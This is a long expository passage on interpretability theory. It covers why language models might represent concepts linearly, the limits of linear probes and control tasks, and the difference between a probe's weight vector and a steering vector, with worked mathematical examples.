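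The theorem has three limitations. If male and female words are equally likely, the log-odds and all the projections are zero, which leaves no direction. The theorem also requires correct log-odds for "man" and "woman" after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", but both words have probability zero there in the model of language, so the data do not determine their ratio. If the concept depends statistically on $k$ other concepts, a more general version of the theorem only confines the projected differences to a subspace of at most $2^k$ dimensions, so with three such concepts there could be eight dimensions instead of one.

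### Where the max-margin theorem enters the proof

Theorem 3 excludes contexts that determine the concept's value. In those contexts, one token of each pair should have probability zero, which the softmax formula approaches only as the scores diverge. Soudry and colleagues analysed this situation.

Theorem 4 keeps just two contexts. One settles the concept as present and the other as absent, and both leave everything else open. Their activations $f_1$ and $f_0$ stay frozen. Let $\Delta_c = g(y_1) - g(y_0)$ for the counterfactual pair $c$. Gradient descent minimizes

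$$\sum_c \Big( e^{-\Delta_c \cdot f_1} + e^{\Delta_c \cdot f_0} \Big).$$

Each $\Delta_c$ appears only in its own two terms, so it is the weight vector of a classifier with two training examples, $f_1$ with label $+1$ and $f_0$ with label $-1$. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that its direction converges to the max-margin direction for those examples. Every pair has the same two examples, so all the differences converge to the same direction, and the cosine between any two of them tends to 1.

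Suppose $f_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $f_0 = (0, 1, 0)$, so the max-margin direction is $(1, -1, 0)$. Suppose also that the king–queen difference starts at $(0, 0, 1)$ and the man–woman difference starts in the opposite direction, at $(0, 0, -1)$. Training never changes the third coordinate of either difference, because that coordinate is zero in both activations. The first two coordinates grow like $\log t$ and $-\log t$ and gradually outweigh the third. With a learning rate of 1, the cosine between the two differences is about 0.98 after a thousand steps and 0.995 after a million.

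The theorem as stated assumes only that $f_1$ and $f_0$ differ, which is not enough. If $f_1 = (2, 0)$ and $f_0 = (1, 0)$, no hyperplane through the origin separates them. The first coordinate of each difference then settles at about 0.23 and the second keeps its starting value, so the pairs may not align. The proof works as long as the two activations are nonzero and do not point in the same direction, which is nearly certain for random vectors in many dimensions.

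In Theorem 5, training updates the activations too. Jiang and colleagues assume that $f_1$, $f_0$ and all the differences $\Delta_c$ start out perpendicular to one another and equally long, which is approximately true of random high-dimensional vectors. Each training step adds a multiple of $f_1 - f_0$ to every $\Delta_c$, adds a multiple of $\sum_c \Delta_c$ to $f_1$, and subtracts that same multiple from $f_0$. These updates continue until all the $\Delta_c$ are parallel to one another and to $f_1 - f_0$, so the representation is matched. The proof in the appendix follows the updates directly, without the max-margin theorem.

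The loss in both theorems covers only part of next-token prediction. It compares "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman" but never "king" with "man". In a full model, each token belongs to one pair for every concept, so different concepts influence the same vectors during training. Jiang and colleagues give an example with three concepts in which the training contexts determine only the first two. The direction for the second concept then depends on the value of the first, and removing this dependence requires a more varied set of contexts. Whether a concept gets one direction therefore depends partly on the training data.

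### Simulations and LLaMA-2

To see what happens outside the fragment, Jiang and colleagues trained the lookup tables on the full cross-entropy loss, using data with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them. The average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept was 0.97 to 0.997 for tokens and 0.97 to 0.99 for contexts, and token differences aligned equally well with context differences. Training with Adam gave averages of at least 0.91.

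Alignment was weaker when some combinations of concepts had no token, as surely happens in real languages. With 12 concepts, the average cosine was still 0.90 for tokens but fell to 0.55 for contexts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that undertraining may be part of the reason.

The evidence from a real model is much weaker. In LLaMA-2, token differences for the same concept aligned to some degree, while those for different concepts were almost perpendicular. Lee and colleagues point out that even random concepts can look nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so the near-perpendicular result is little evidence.

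Jiang and colleagues also tested the prediction that context differences align with token differences. They used Winograd schemas, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, a truck overtakes a bus "because it was going so fast" or "because it was going so slow". The average cosine between the context and token differences was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Jiang and colleagues argue that low values are unsurprising in natural language and that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension. They nonetheless call the partial alignment strong validation of the theory. That seems too generous, because although matching pairs aligned better than non-matching ones, as predicted, a cosine of 0.042 is an angle of almost 88 degrees, which is close to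 perpendicular.

The paper uses "steering vectors" only as a name for counterfactual differences, meaning $g(y_1) - g(y_0)$ and its counterpart for contexts. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether adding any of these vectors to LLaMA-2's activations changed its output.

### Steering at the last layer

We can nevertheless derive a steering result from parallel differences. If we add $av$ to the last activation, the log-odds of $y_1$ against $y_0$ change by

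$$\big(f(x) + av\big) \cdot \big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big) - f(x) \cdot \big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big) = a\, v \cdot \big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big).$$

The shift does not depend on the context $x$. If the concept is linearly encoded, the shift equals $a\lambda\,(v \cdot u)$. Choosing $v = u$ gives $a\lambda$, which is positive for every pair, so one vector moves "king" towards "queen" and "man" towards "woman" in all contexts. A random control vector of the same length typically has an effect $1/\sqrt{d}$ as large, or 1/64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The steering claim therefore holds if the behaviour of interest is the log-odds of counterfactual pairs.

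Linear separability also follows for contexts that determine whether the concept is present. Suppose that in each such context the model gives a higher probability to the correct token of some counterfactual pair than to the other token. Then $u \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent, so the hyperplane $u \cdot f = 0$ separates the two groups. The differences must be parallel because different contexts involve different pairs.

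Parallel differences are sufficient for steering but not necessary, since $v$ only needs a positive inner product with every difference. If the differences are linearly independent, which is possible only when there are no more pairs than dimensions, the equations $v \cdot (g(y_1) - g(y_0)) = 1$ have a solution. A vector that shifts the log-odds of fifty word pairs would therefore normally exist in a 4,096-dimensional model even if the words were paired at random. The advantage of parallel differences is that a direction estimated from some pairs also works for the others.

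A shift in log-odds can also fail to produce the intended word. Suppose that "king", "queen" and "monarch" have scores 2, 1 and 0, and that $v$ has inner products 0, 1 and 3 with their unembedding vectors. Adding $2v$ changes the scores to 2, 3 and 6. "Queen" now scores higher than "king", as intended, but its probability falls from 24% to 5% because "monarch" now has the highest score.

Finally, the derivation requires a concept that distinguishes pairs of next tokens, as gender and language often do. Lee and colleagues note that counterfactual pairs do not fit some of the features researchers study, such as one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

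### Why the derivation stops at the last layer

Lee et al. object that researchers use these results to justify claims about layers that the proofs do not cover. Park et al. and Jiang et al. both define the model by the softmax formula above, in which $f(x)$ is the vector immediately before the unembedding, so their guarantees apply only to that vector.

The reason is visible in the algebra. Let $h$ be an activation at an earlier layer and $G(h)$ the last activation that the remaining layers compute from it. Adding $av$ to $h$ changes the log-odds by

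$$\big(G(h + av) - G(h)\big) \cdot \big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big).$$

Unless $G$ is linear, this change depends on $h$. Suppose the remaining layers use two ReLU units to compute $G(h) = \max(0, h) + \max(0, -h) = |h|$ from a single number $h$, and that $g(y_1) - g(y_0) = 1$ for every pair. The last layer meets the definition of linear encoding. But adding 1 at the earlier layer raises the log-odds by 1 when $h = 2$ and lowers them by 1 when $h = -2$. Adding a larger number can raise them for both inputs, but no fixed number works for every input, because adding $a$ lowers the log-odds by $|a|$ when $h = -a$.

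In a transformer, the residual stream carries $av$ forward to the last layer. But the altered activation also changes the outputs of the later layers, and the theorems put no limit on that change. Most transformers also rescale the residual stream just before the unembedding, so even at the end of the network the derivation is exact only after the rescaling.

The restriction matters because the theory explains linear structure at the last layer, while experiments tend to find the strongest effects earlier in the network. According to Lee and colleagues, studies consistently report the clearest linear separability, the lowest probe error and the most effective steering at intermediate layers. One study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, found that both probing and steering worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. The nonlinear representations in the survey came most often from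 the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

### Margins for next-token prediction

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) also stays at the last layer but treats the training text more realistically, extending margin theory to contexts that recur with different next tokens. It groups the repetitions, so each distinct context has a set of tokens that follow it somewhere in the data, with their frequencies, and a much larger set that never follow it. For example, "She is excellent at her role as a" might precede "doctor" and "lawyer" but not "run".

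The lowest possible loss is now the entropy of the data instead of zero. The loss can approach this minimum if some unembedding matrix gives the tokens that follow each context the right log-odds relative to one another, and if the matrix can also grow in a direction that raises all of those tokens equally above the ones that never follow. When both are possible, gradient descent on the unembedding matrix, with the activations frozen, makes the part of the matrix that sets the log-odds converge to a finite value. The rest grows without limit, and its direction approaches that of the solution with the largest margin between tokens that follow and tokens that don't. If "doctor" follows a context two-thirds of the time, "lawyer" one-third and "run" never, the gap between the scores of "doctor" and "lawyer" settles at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the gap between either of them and "run" keeps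 growing.

Thrampoulidis proves that both conditions hold if the activations of the distinct contexts are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are contexts. A language model with 4,096-dimensional activations is trained on far more contexts than that. Both conditions may still hold for such a model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also takes the activations as fixed and uses next tokens as labels, so it doesn't show how any hidden concept comes to have a direction.

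Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, let the activations vary by giving each context a freely adjustable vector, much like the lookup table of Jiang and colleagues. They analyze the solutions reached as a penalty on large weights shrinks to zero, which they use as a proxy for long training by gradient descent. Their analysis assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary. Llama-2-7B doesn't meet this condition, because it has nearly eight times as many tokens as dimensions.

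One paper finds that training makes the representations of two contexts point in the same direction if exactly the same set of tokens follows both, even if those tokens' frequencies differ. In a four-layer transformer with a 104-word vocabulary, trained almost to the lowest possible loss, the similarities between context representations closely resembled the predicted ones.

### How semantic axes can form without parallel differences

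In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) look for concepts in this geometry. They start from a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each context. Each entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 otherwise, minus the column's average. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a ranked list of patterns, each of which contrasts some words and contexts with others. They call each pattern a concept, and these patterns are approximately the axes of the trained word and context vectors.

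A small case shows how an unlabelled category can become an axis. Let "cat" and "trout" both follow "The organism that moves is the", and let "oak" and "tulip" both follow "The organism that has roots is the". Add four contexts that each precede only one of the four words. The strongest pattern, with singular value $\sqrt3$, contrasts the two animals with the two plants. The other two, with singular value 1, contrast "cat" with "trout" and "oak" with "tulip". Up to rotation and overall scale, the predicted word vectors are

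$$\text{cat} = (0.66, 0.71, 0), \quad \text{trout} = (0.66, -0.71, 0), \quad \text{oak} = (-0.66, 0, 0.71), \quad \text{tulip} = (-0.66, 0, -0.71).$$

The first coordinate linearly separates animals from plants. Adding a vector along the first axis to the last activation raises the log-odds of every animal against every plant by the same amount. But the vectors cat minus oak and trout minus tulip are 74 degrees apart, and the angle is the same if cat is paired with tulip and trout with oak. So the animal–plant contrast is separable and steerable at the last layer, but it is not linearly encoded in the sense of Jiang and colleagues.

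In this theory, many familiar categories correspond to combinations of axes. In a larger example, Zhao and Thrampoulidis identify "animal" by its sign on one axis, "mammal" by its signs on two and "feline" by its signs on three. A category defined by two signs occupies a quadrant rather than one side of a hyperplane, so there may be no single direction that picks it out. They also show that axes with larger singular values form earlier in training, but this result assumes a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy.

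Some evidence from real language models suggests that word statistics matter. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that linear relations tended to appear for facts whose subject and object often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives.

### Neural collapse

If contexts become similar because they share next tokens, contexts that share none should not become similar. Theory and experiments on classifiers support this. In 2020 researchers found that image classifiers trained far beyond zero training error reach a state now called neural collapse. The last activations of all examples in a class merge into one point, and the points for the $K$ classes form a simplex, in which every pair of classes is equally far apart, so trucks are as far from cars as from dogs. After centring, the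 points are equally far from the origin and the cosine between any two is $-1/(K-1)$.

*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) points out that this conflicts with what researchers see in language models. Most long contexts occur only once in the training text, so each has a single next token. Theory predicts collapse under that condition, but language models still learn that some contexts are alike.

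To study the conflict, they trained transformers on toy languages. The simplest has two colours and four shapes. Each of its 800 inputs describes a colour and a shape and has one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels are unrelated symbols, so nothing in the loss indicates that red circles resemble red squares. Yet early in training, the similarity between two inputs' last activations was proportional to the number of attributes the inputs shared. In some models, this pattern accounted for nearly all the structure in the activations. With enough capacity and up to 10,000 passes through the data, the pattern faded and the activations approached the simplex. The pattern also formed and faded in two more elaborate languages, but it faded less completely.

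They also prove two results for a simpler model, which adds up the vectors of the input tokens and rescales the sum to length 1. Under assumptions about the starting point, the first step of gradient descent moves the activations towards the geometry of shared attributes. If training reaches a global minimum of the loss, the activations form a simplex. Without the rescaling, the model instead converges to a geometry organized by shared attributes.

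In an idealized early stage, each activation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. Red circle minus blue circle then equals red square minus blue square, so colour is linearly encoded. In the simplex after collapse, those two differences are perpendicular instead of equal. Colour is still linearly separable, but so is any other split of the eight labels into two groups of four. If the class points have length 1, every such split has the same margin, $1/\sqrt7 \approx 0.38$. Separability after collapse is therefore no evidence that the network represents colour rather than an arbitrary list of labels.

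Steering also becomes less precise. Suppose the final weights match the class points at both stages, and we add the mean difference between red and blue inputs to the activation for a blue circle. In the early geometry, this gives exactly the activation for a red circle. In the simplex, it raises the scores of all four red labels equally, so adding a large enough multiple makes the network predict "red" but no longer identify the shape.

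Longer training therefore makes differences parallel in the model of Jiang and colleagues but destroys parallel differences in this one. The training data explain much of the contrast. Jiang and colleagues include contexts that leave some concepts unspecified, so different contexts share possible next tokens. In the colour–shape language, every input has one correct label.

Real training text contains both kinds of context, since short contexts recur and long ones rarely do. Language models also typically see most of their text about once rather than thousands of times, and *Structure Before Collapse* leaves open what happens in that case. In the same experiments, collapse was generally strongest near the output, and semantic structure could survive in earlier layers. This may partly explain why probes and steering vectors work better in those layers, although the theorems do not cover this.

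### The theorems compared

None of the theorems proves the decodability claim, because each either covers only the training contexts or assumes that new sentences have the same activations as old ones. The last column includes consequences derived above, all of which hold only at the last layer.

| Theorem | Main assumptions | Which of the three claims it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, matching log-odds | Every pair has the same log-odds in all contexts that leave the concept open | Steering of those log-odds, unless the two values are equally likely |
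| Jiang and colleagues, frozen activations | Two contexts that do not point in the same direction; exponential loss on counterfactual pairs only | Steering in the limit of long training; separability of the two contexts is an assumption |
| Jiang and colleagues, joint training | The same loss; perpendicular starting vectors of equal length | Steering in the limit, and separability of the two contexts |
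| Thrampoulidis, next-token margins | Frozen activations; the data allow the loss to approach its entropy bound | None for hidden concepts; it identifies the unembedding matrix that training approaches |
| Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, learned activations | One free vector per context; at least as many dimensions as tokens; a vanishing weight penalty in place of gradient descent | None for hidden concepts; contexts with the same possible next tokens align |
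| Zhao and Thrampoulidis, semantic axes | The same, with the centred word–context matrix as an approximation | Separability and steering for a concept that matches the sign on one axis |
| *Structure Before Collapse*, final geometry | Rescaled sums of token vectors; balanced labels; training reaches a global minimum | Separability of every grouping of the trained labels, meaningful or not |

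## When does a linear probe's success say something about the model?

None of the theorems above proves that a probe will work on new inputs, so evidence for the decodability claim must come from probes fitted to real activations. A probe's success is informative only if the probe would have done worse on activations that carried no information about the concept. Training accuracy usually fails this condition, and held-out accuracy only partly meets it.

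### Separability that comes free

Cover's counting theorem gives the number of ways to label a set of points so that a hyperplane separates the two classes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, considers $N$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position, which means that every subset of $d$ or fewer points is linearly independent. Of the $2^N$ possible labellings, hyperplanes through the origin separate exactly

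$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

An intercept, added as before through a constant input, replaces $d$ by $d+1$.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Suppose we add one point to a set of $N$. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of the new set. It extends to two if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts that point on either side. A hyperplane that must pass through a given point has one degree of freedom fewer, so this happens for $C(N, d-1)$ labellings. Therefore

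$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1),$$

and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum.

The four points used earlier to illustrate gradient descent can be labelled in 16 ways. With an intercept, the formula gives $C(4,3) = 14$ linearly separable labellings. The other two are the relabelling that no line could separate, with each class at opposite corners, and its reverse.

When $N \le d$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^N$, so every labelling is separable. When $N = 2d$, the sum is exactly half of $2^N$. In 4,096 dimensions, hyperplanes through the origin therefore separate all labellings of 4,096 activations and half of the labellings of 8,192. The separable share drops abruptly around 8,192, from about 98% for 8,000 activations to about 1% for 8,400. Adding an intercept barely changes these figures.

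Cover's count assumes general position, and *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that the count is lower without it. If all the points lie in a subspace, the theorem applies with the dimension of that subspace, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) explains. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends this to data made up of several low-dimensional pieces. Most labellings of such data stop being separable once the number of examples exceeds twice the smallest dimension that any piece spans. Activations with 4,096 coordinates that span only 500 dimensions would reach that point at about 1,000 examples. Activations that lie close to such a subspace, but not in it, can still be in general position. Cover's count for 4,096 dimensions then holds, though the margins may be tiny.

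A probe's direction, like its training accuracy, can be uninformative about the model. Soudry and colleagues proved that on separable data, the direction of an unregularized logistic probe approaches the max-margin direction during training. If 1,000 activations of length 1 are perpendicular to one another and have random labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the max-margin direction is $\sum_i y_i x_i$. This direction gives each training activation a score equal to its label and gives any activation perpendicular to all of them a score of 0, so the probe has only memorized the random labels.

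If the classes form real clusters, a few untypical examples may still determine the probe's direction. Only support vectors affect the direction, and an example is always a support vector if a probe trained without it would misclassify it. A handful of mislabelled statements can therefore rotate the probe, while many typical statements have no effect. A penalty on large weights reduces this problem because every example then keeps some influence.

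### What held-out accuracy adds

No probe can predict fresh coin tosses better than chance, so a held-out test detects memorization. With 1,000 held-out examples, half of them positive, 60% accuracy is more than six standard errors above chance.

A probe that separates its training set can still fail on held-out data. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that separate the training set put it in one class and others put it in the other. If the training set is 8,192 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions, with a labelling chosen at random from the separable ones, a new point is ambiguous with a probability of about 98%. With twice as many training points, the probability is still about one third. This analysis leaves out data in which the members of a class bunch together. If a probe does well on new inputs, its two classes probably bunch in some systematic way.

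Held-out accuracy doesn't identify what the members of a class have in common. Suppose half the passages in a dataset are about Christmas, and the word "December" occurs in 90% of those and 10% of the others. A probe that responds only to "December" is right on 90% of held-out passages but wrong on every passage about Christmas in July that doesn't mention December. Its accuracy would stay at about 90% on more test data from the same source.

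Networks can build such correlations into their activations. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. When the compression was tight, or when training penalized large weights, words that tend to occur together received similar directions. The presence of "December" then helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". This sharing makes reconstruction more efficient on ordinary text but causes errors on text with different correlations. A linear probe for "Christmas" on such activations would partly respond to "December" too, even if its training labels were all correct.

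### Control tasks and untrained networks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied a more basic shortcut. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. A probe might decode the part of speech that ELMo had computed from context, or it might identify the word and output the usual tag it had memorized for that word.

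To measure the second ability, they used a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept in every sentence. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, but a probe that identifies words can still score well because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table compares a linear probe with a neural probe that has one hidden layer of 1,000 units. All figures are percentages of words tagged correctly.

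| Activations | Linear, real tags | Linear, random tags | Neural, real tags | Neural, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 97.0 | 88.2 |

On ELMo's first layer, the two probes do equally well on real tags, but the neural probe can also memorize almost any assignment of tags to words. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had represented grammar. Cutting the probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain neural probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

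The untrained layer, a second kind of baseline, is a recurrent network with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors, so it has learned nothing about context. A linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy on it is still within 0.3 points of its accuracy on ELMo's second layer. Random layers preserve much of the information in their input, and a word's identity is usually enough to guess its part of speech. Part-of-speech accuracy therefore barely shows the effect of training, but accuracy on random tags is about 10 points lower on the second layer than on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe on the second layer relies less on word identity and more on what ELMo computed from context. They also cite a 2018 study in which trained networks clearly beat untrained ones when the probes had fewer training examples.

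This inference uses control accuracy as a measure of the activations, but Hewitt and Liang introduced the control as a task that only the probe itself can learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested that assumption and found that control accuracy was substantially lower on a random model than on a trained one. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks little like real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization.

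A probe can have low selectivity even when the concept is present, since activations can encode both word identity and grammar very clearly. According to Barez and colleagues, low selectivity leaves open whether the probe exploited spurious features. High selectivity is better evidence, but only against the shortcut that the control task preserves. Shuffling the labels completely removes every shortcut along with the concept, so a control probe will score at chance on held-out data almost by definition. Beating it rules out little beyond chance and faulty data handling.

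A good control removes the concept but keeps the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning lead to success on a task. A probe could do well by detecting a state's position in the text and predicting that position's success rate. One of the study's controls therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position cannot explain that difference, although other properties, such as the difficulty of the question, still could.

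### Choosing the concept: Othello

The Othello network mentioned earlier shows that the choice of labels can make a linear probe fail even when the network's activations contain the information. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from these activations, while linear probes did poorly. The nonlinear probes were 64 two-layer networks, each classifying one square as black, white or blank, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025).

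Nanda introduced the labels "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the accuracy of linear probes for these labels rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% in the last three of eight. The new labels suit the task better because the model predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends only on which pieces belong to the player and which to the opponent.

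A small calculation shows how the first labelling can defeat a linear probe. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a piece is "mine" and $-1$ if it is "yours", and let $p$ be $+1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. The piece is black when the product $mp$ is $+1$. Suppose the activation stores $m$ and $p$ as two coordinates. Then

$$\text{black: } (1, 1),\ (-1, -1) \qquad\qquad \text{white: } (1, -1),\ (-1, 1).$$

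The two colour classes have the same midpoint, so no line separates them, but the first coordinate alone separates "mine" from "yours". A two-layer probe can compute the product of the coordinates and so read the colour correctly, even if the network never computed colour.

The choice of inputs matters in the same way. If we keep only positions where Black is to move, "black" and "mine" become the same label, and a linear probe for colour succeeds. A failed linear probe is therefore evidence only about one labelling on one set of inputs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) used probes and also changed the model's moves by adding vectors to its activations, which is evidence for the steering claim.

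### Linear representation and linear accessibility

A linear probe may fail even for a feature that the network stores along a direction. Garg and colleagues proved this gap between what they call linear representation, where features add up linearly, and linear accessibility, where linear probes can read the features.

Suppose a network with two-dimensional activations stores "French" at $(1, 0)$, "legal" at $(0, 1)$ and "sarcastic" at $(0.4, 0.4)$, and at most one of these features is present at a time. All three are linearly represented. But $(0.4, 0.4)$ lies inside the triangle formed by the other two points and the origin, which is the activation when no feature is present, so no line separates "sarcastic" from the other three points. A nonlinear decoder can still identify "sarcastic", because the four points are distinct.

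A feature can also be accessible to a linear probe without being represented linearly. Suppose a sentiment score $z$ between $-1$ and $1$ produces the activation $(z, z^2)$. A linear probe recovers $z$ perfectly from the first coordinate, but the activations lie on a curve, and doubling the score does not double the activation.

Requiring linear accessibility for every combination of up to $k$ active features is what raises the cost to roughly $k^2$ dimensions. To show that about $k^2$ dimensions are enough, Garg and colleagues give each of $m$ features a random direction with entries $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$ and use the same vector as its probe. If any two of these vectors have an inner product smaller than $\epsilon/k$ in absolute value, then $k$ active features together disturb a reading by less than $\epsilon$. Random vectors can achieve this once $d$ slightly exceeds

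$$\frac{4k^2 \ln m}{\epsilon^2}.$$

An error below $\epsilon = 1/2$ distinguishes an absent feature, with strength 0, from a present one, with strength 1. In 4,096 dimensions, the formula then allows a million features if at most four are active at once. Other constructions might do somewhat better, but Garg and colleagues prove that none can avoid the roughly quadratic growth. The same limit applies if the probes only have to classify features as present or absent, and adding an intercept or a ReLU to each probe doesn't remove it.

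The quadratic cost comes from requiring success on every combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks only that the probes work with high probability on any one combination, when feature directions are random. If there is no other noise, it is enough that

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{2m}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. With the same million features, the same tolerance and a 1% chance of failure, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active features instead of four.

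A probe can have high average accuracy and still always fail on some rare combinations of features, and a random sample of test inputs may contain none of them. Vompa's formula also assumes independent random directions, whereas experiments by Prieto and colleagues suggest that related features share directions. Sharing helps on familiar combinations, so average accuracy may rise while accuracy on unfamiliar combinations falls.

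### Weak and strong decodability

A more demanding test deliberately changes the concept's value in the input and checks whether the probe's prediction changes to match. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan et al., 2026) calls a concept weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new inputs from the training distribution. The concept is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, also predicts the new label $y(T(x))$ from the new activation $h(T(x))$ after a transformation $T$ has changed the parts of the input that the concept depends on.

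Their example is a robot told to pick up a red mug, with a probe that estimates the height of the object named in the instruction. If every training instruction names the red mug, the probe can pass the weak test by always reporting the mug's height, without using the instruction. Changing the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl" would reveal the problem, because the probe would still report the mug's height.

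Bhardwaj and colleagues ran this kind of test on $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe on an early layer explained 95% of the variance in task progress, measured as the fraction of the task's duration still remaining. They then changed the object in the instruction, for instance from a pear to an apple, but kept the images of the robot handling the pear. The probe's output barely changed, so it was apparently tracking what the robot was doing, regardless of the instruction.

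Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a second probe, at layer 10, on a dataset that included swapped instructions, all labelled "no progress". This probe did respond to the swaps, but it explained only 33% of the variance on ordinary inputs. They conclude that progress is strongly decodable, which seems too strong. As they acknowledge, the "no progress" label is a stand-in, because the true progress on a swapped task is hard to define. The probe could predict this label by detecting a mismatch between the instruction and the images, without estimating progress on the new task. It had also been trained on this kind of swap. The result shows that information about the instruction is linearly readable at layer 10.

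Strong decodability is always relative to a transformation. A probe that stays accurate when the object changes may still fail when the lighting changes. Researchers can test only the changes they think of, and each test needs correctly labeled inputs, which may be hard to produce.

### When prediction is enough

Most of these problems concern what a probe reveals about the network. For monitoring, we may only need the probe to be accurate. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. In a study of representations, this is a confounder, because the probe's accuracy may come from its own ability to learn the task. In a monitor, that ability is useful, and low selectivity is not a problem if the detector works on the inputs it will receive.

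Bhardwaj and colleagues turned an early-layer progress probe into an alarm. It compares the predicted fraction of the task remaining with the fraction expected from the elapsed time, and flags the situation as unlike the robot's training if the prediction lags too far behind schedule. The alarm needs no labelled examples of such situations, yet it was competitive with detectors trained on them. The predictions of probes at this layer did not depend on the instruction, and pushing the activations along the probe direction did not steer the robot. The alarm was still useful because a stalled task showed up in the signal that the probe did read.

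A monitor can use a shortcut as long as the shortcut remains reliable. The probe that detects Christmas through the word "December" works until it is applied to the passages about July. The relevant test data are therefore inputs like those in deployment, including attempts to evade the monitor if people may make them. Probes can fail when the context changes, which is a serious problem for audits.

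A probe's usefulness also depends on how common its target is. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt at a crime, and a probe catches 95% of these attempts but wrongly flags 1% of other requests. Its AUROC could easily be 0.97 or more, but it would raise about 105 false alarms for every attempt it caught. That may be fine if a second, more intensive check follows, but it is too many false alarms to block every flagged request automatically.

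## Why is a probe's weight vector not automatically a steering vector?

A probe's weight vector and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, although software stores both as lists of $d$ numbers. The probe's weights define a function that turns an activation into a score, while a steering vector is a displacement that moves one activation to another. Converting the function into a displacement requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and the probe's weights don't determine one.

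Suppose a probe has weights $w = (1, 0)$, so its score is the first coordinate. Adding $(1, 0)$ to an activation raises the score by 1, but so does adding $(1, 5)$ or $(1, -20)$. In 4,096 dimensions, the displacements that raise a probe's score by 1 form a 4,095-dimensional family, and the later layers may respond differently to each. Steering along $w$ means choosing the shortest displacement in that family, which makes sense only if ordinary length, in the coordinates the network happens to use, is the right measure of a change's size.

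### What a change of coordinates does

Suppose we describe the activations in new coordinates, $h' = Ah$ for an invertible matrix $A$, and adjust the next layer to undo the change. The network still computes the same function. The activation $h + v$ becomes $Ah + Av$, so the displacement $v$ becomes $Av$. The probe has to give every input the same score as before, so its new weights must satisfy $w' \cdot Ah = w \cdot h$ for all $h$. Therefore

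$$v' = Av, \qquad w' = A^{-\top} w,$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose of $A$. If $A$ doubles the second coordinate, the displacement $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1, 2)$, while the probe $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1, \tfrac12)$. The two lists of numbers were identical before the change and point in different directions after it. "Push along the probe direction" therefore describes different interventions in two versions of the same network.

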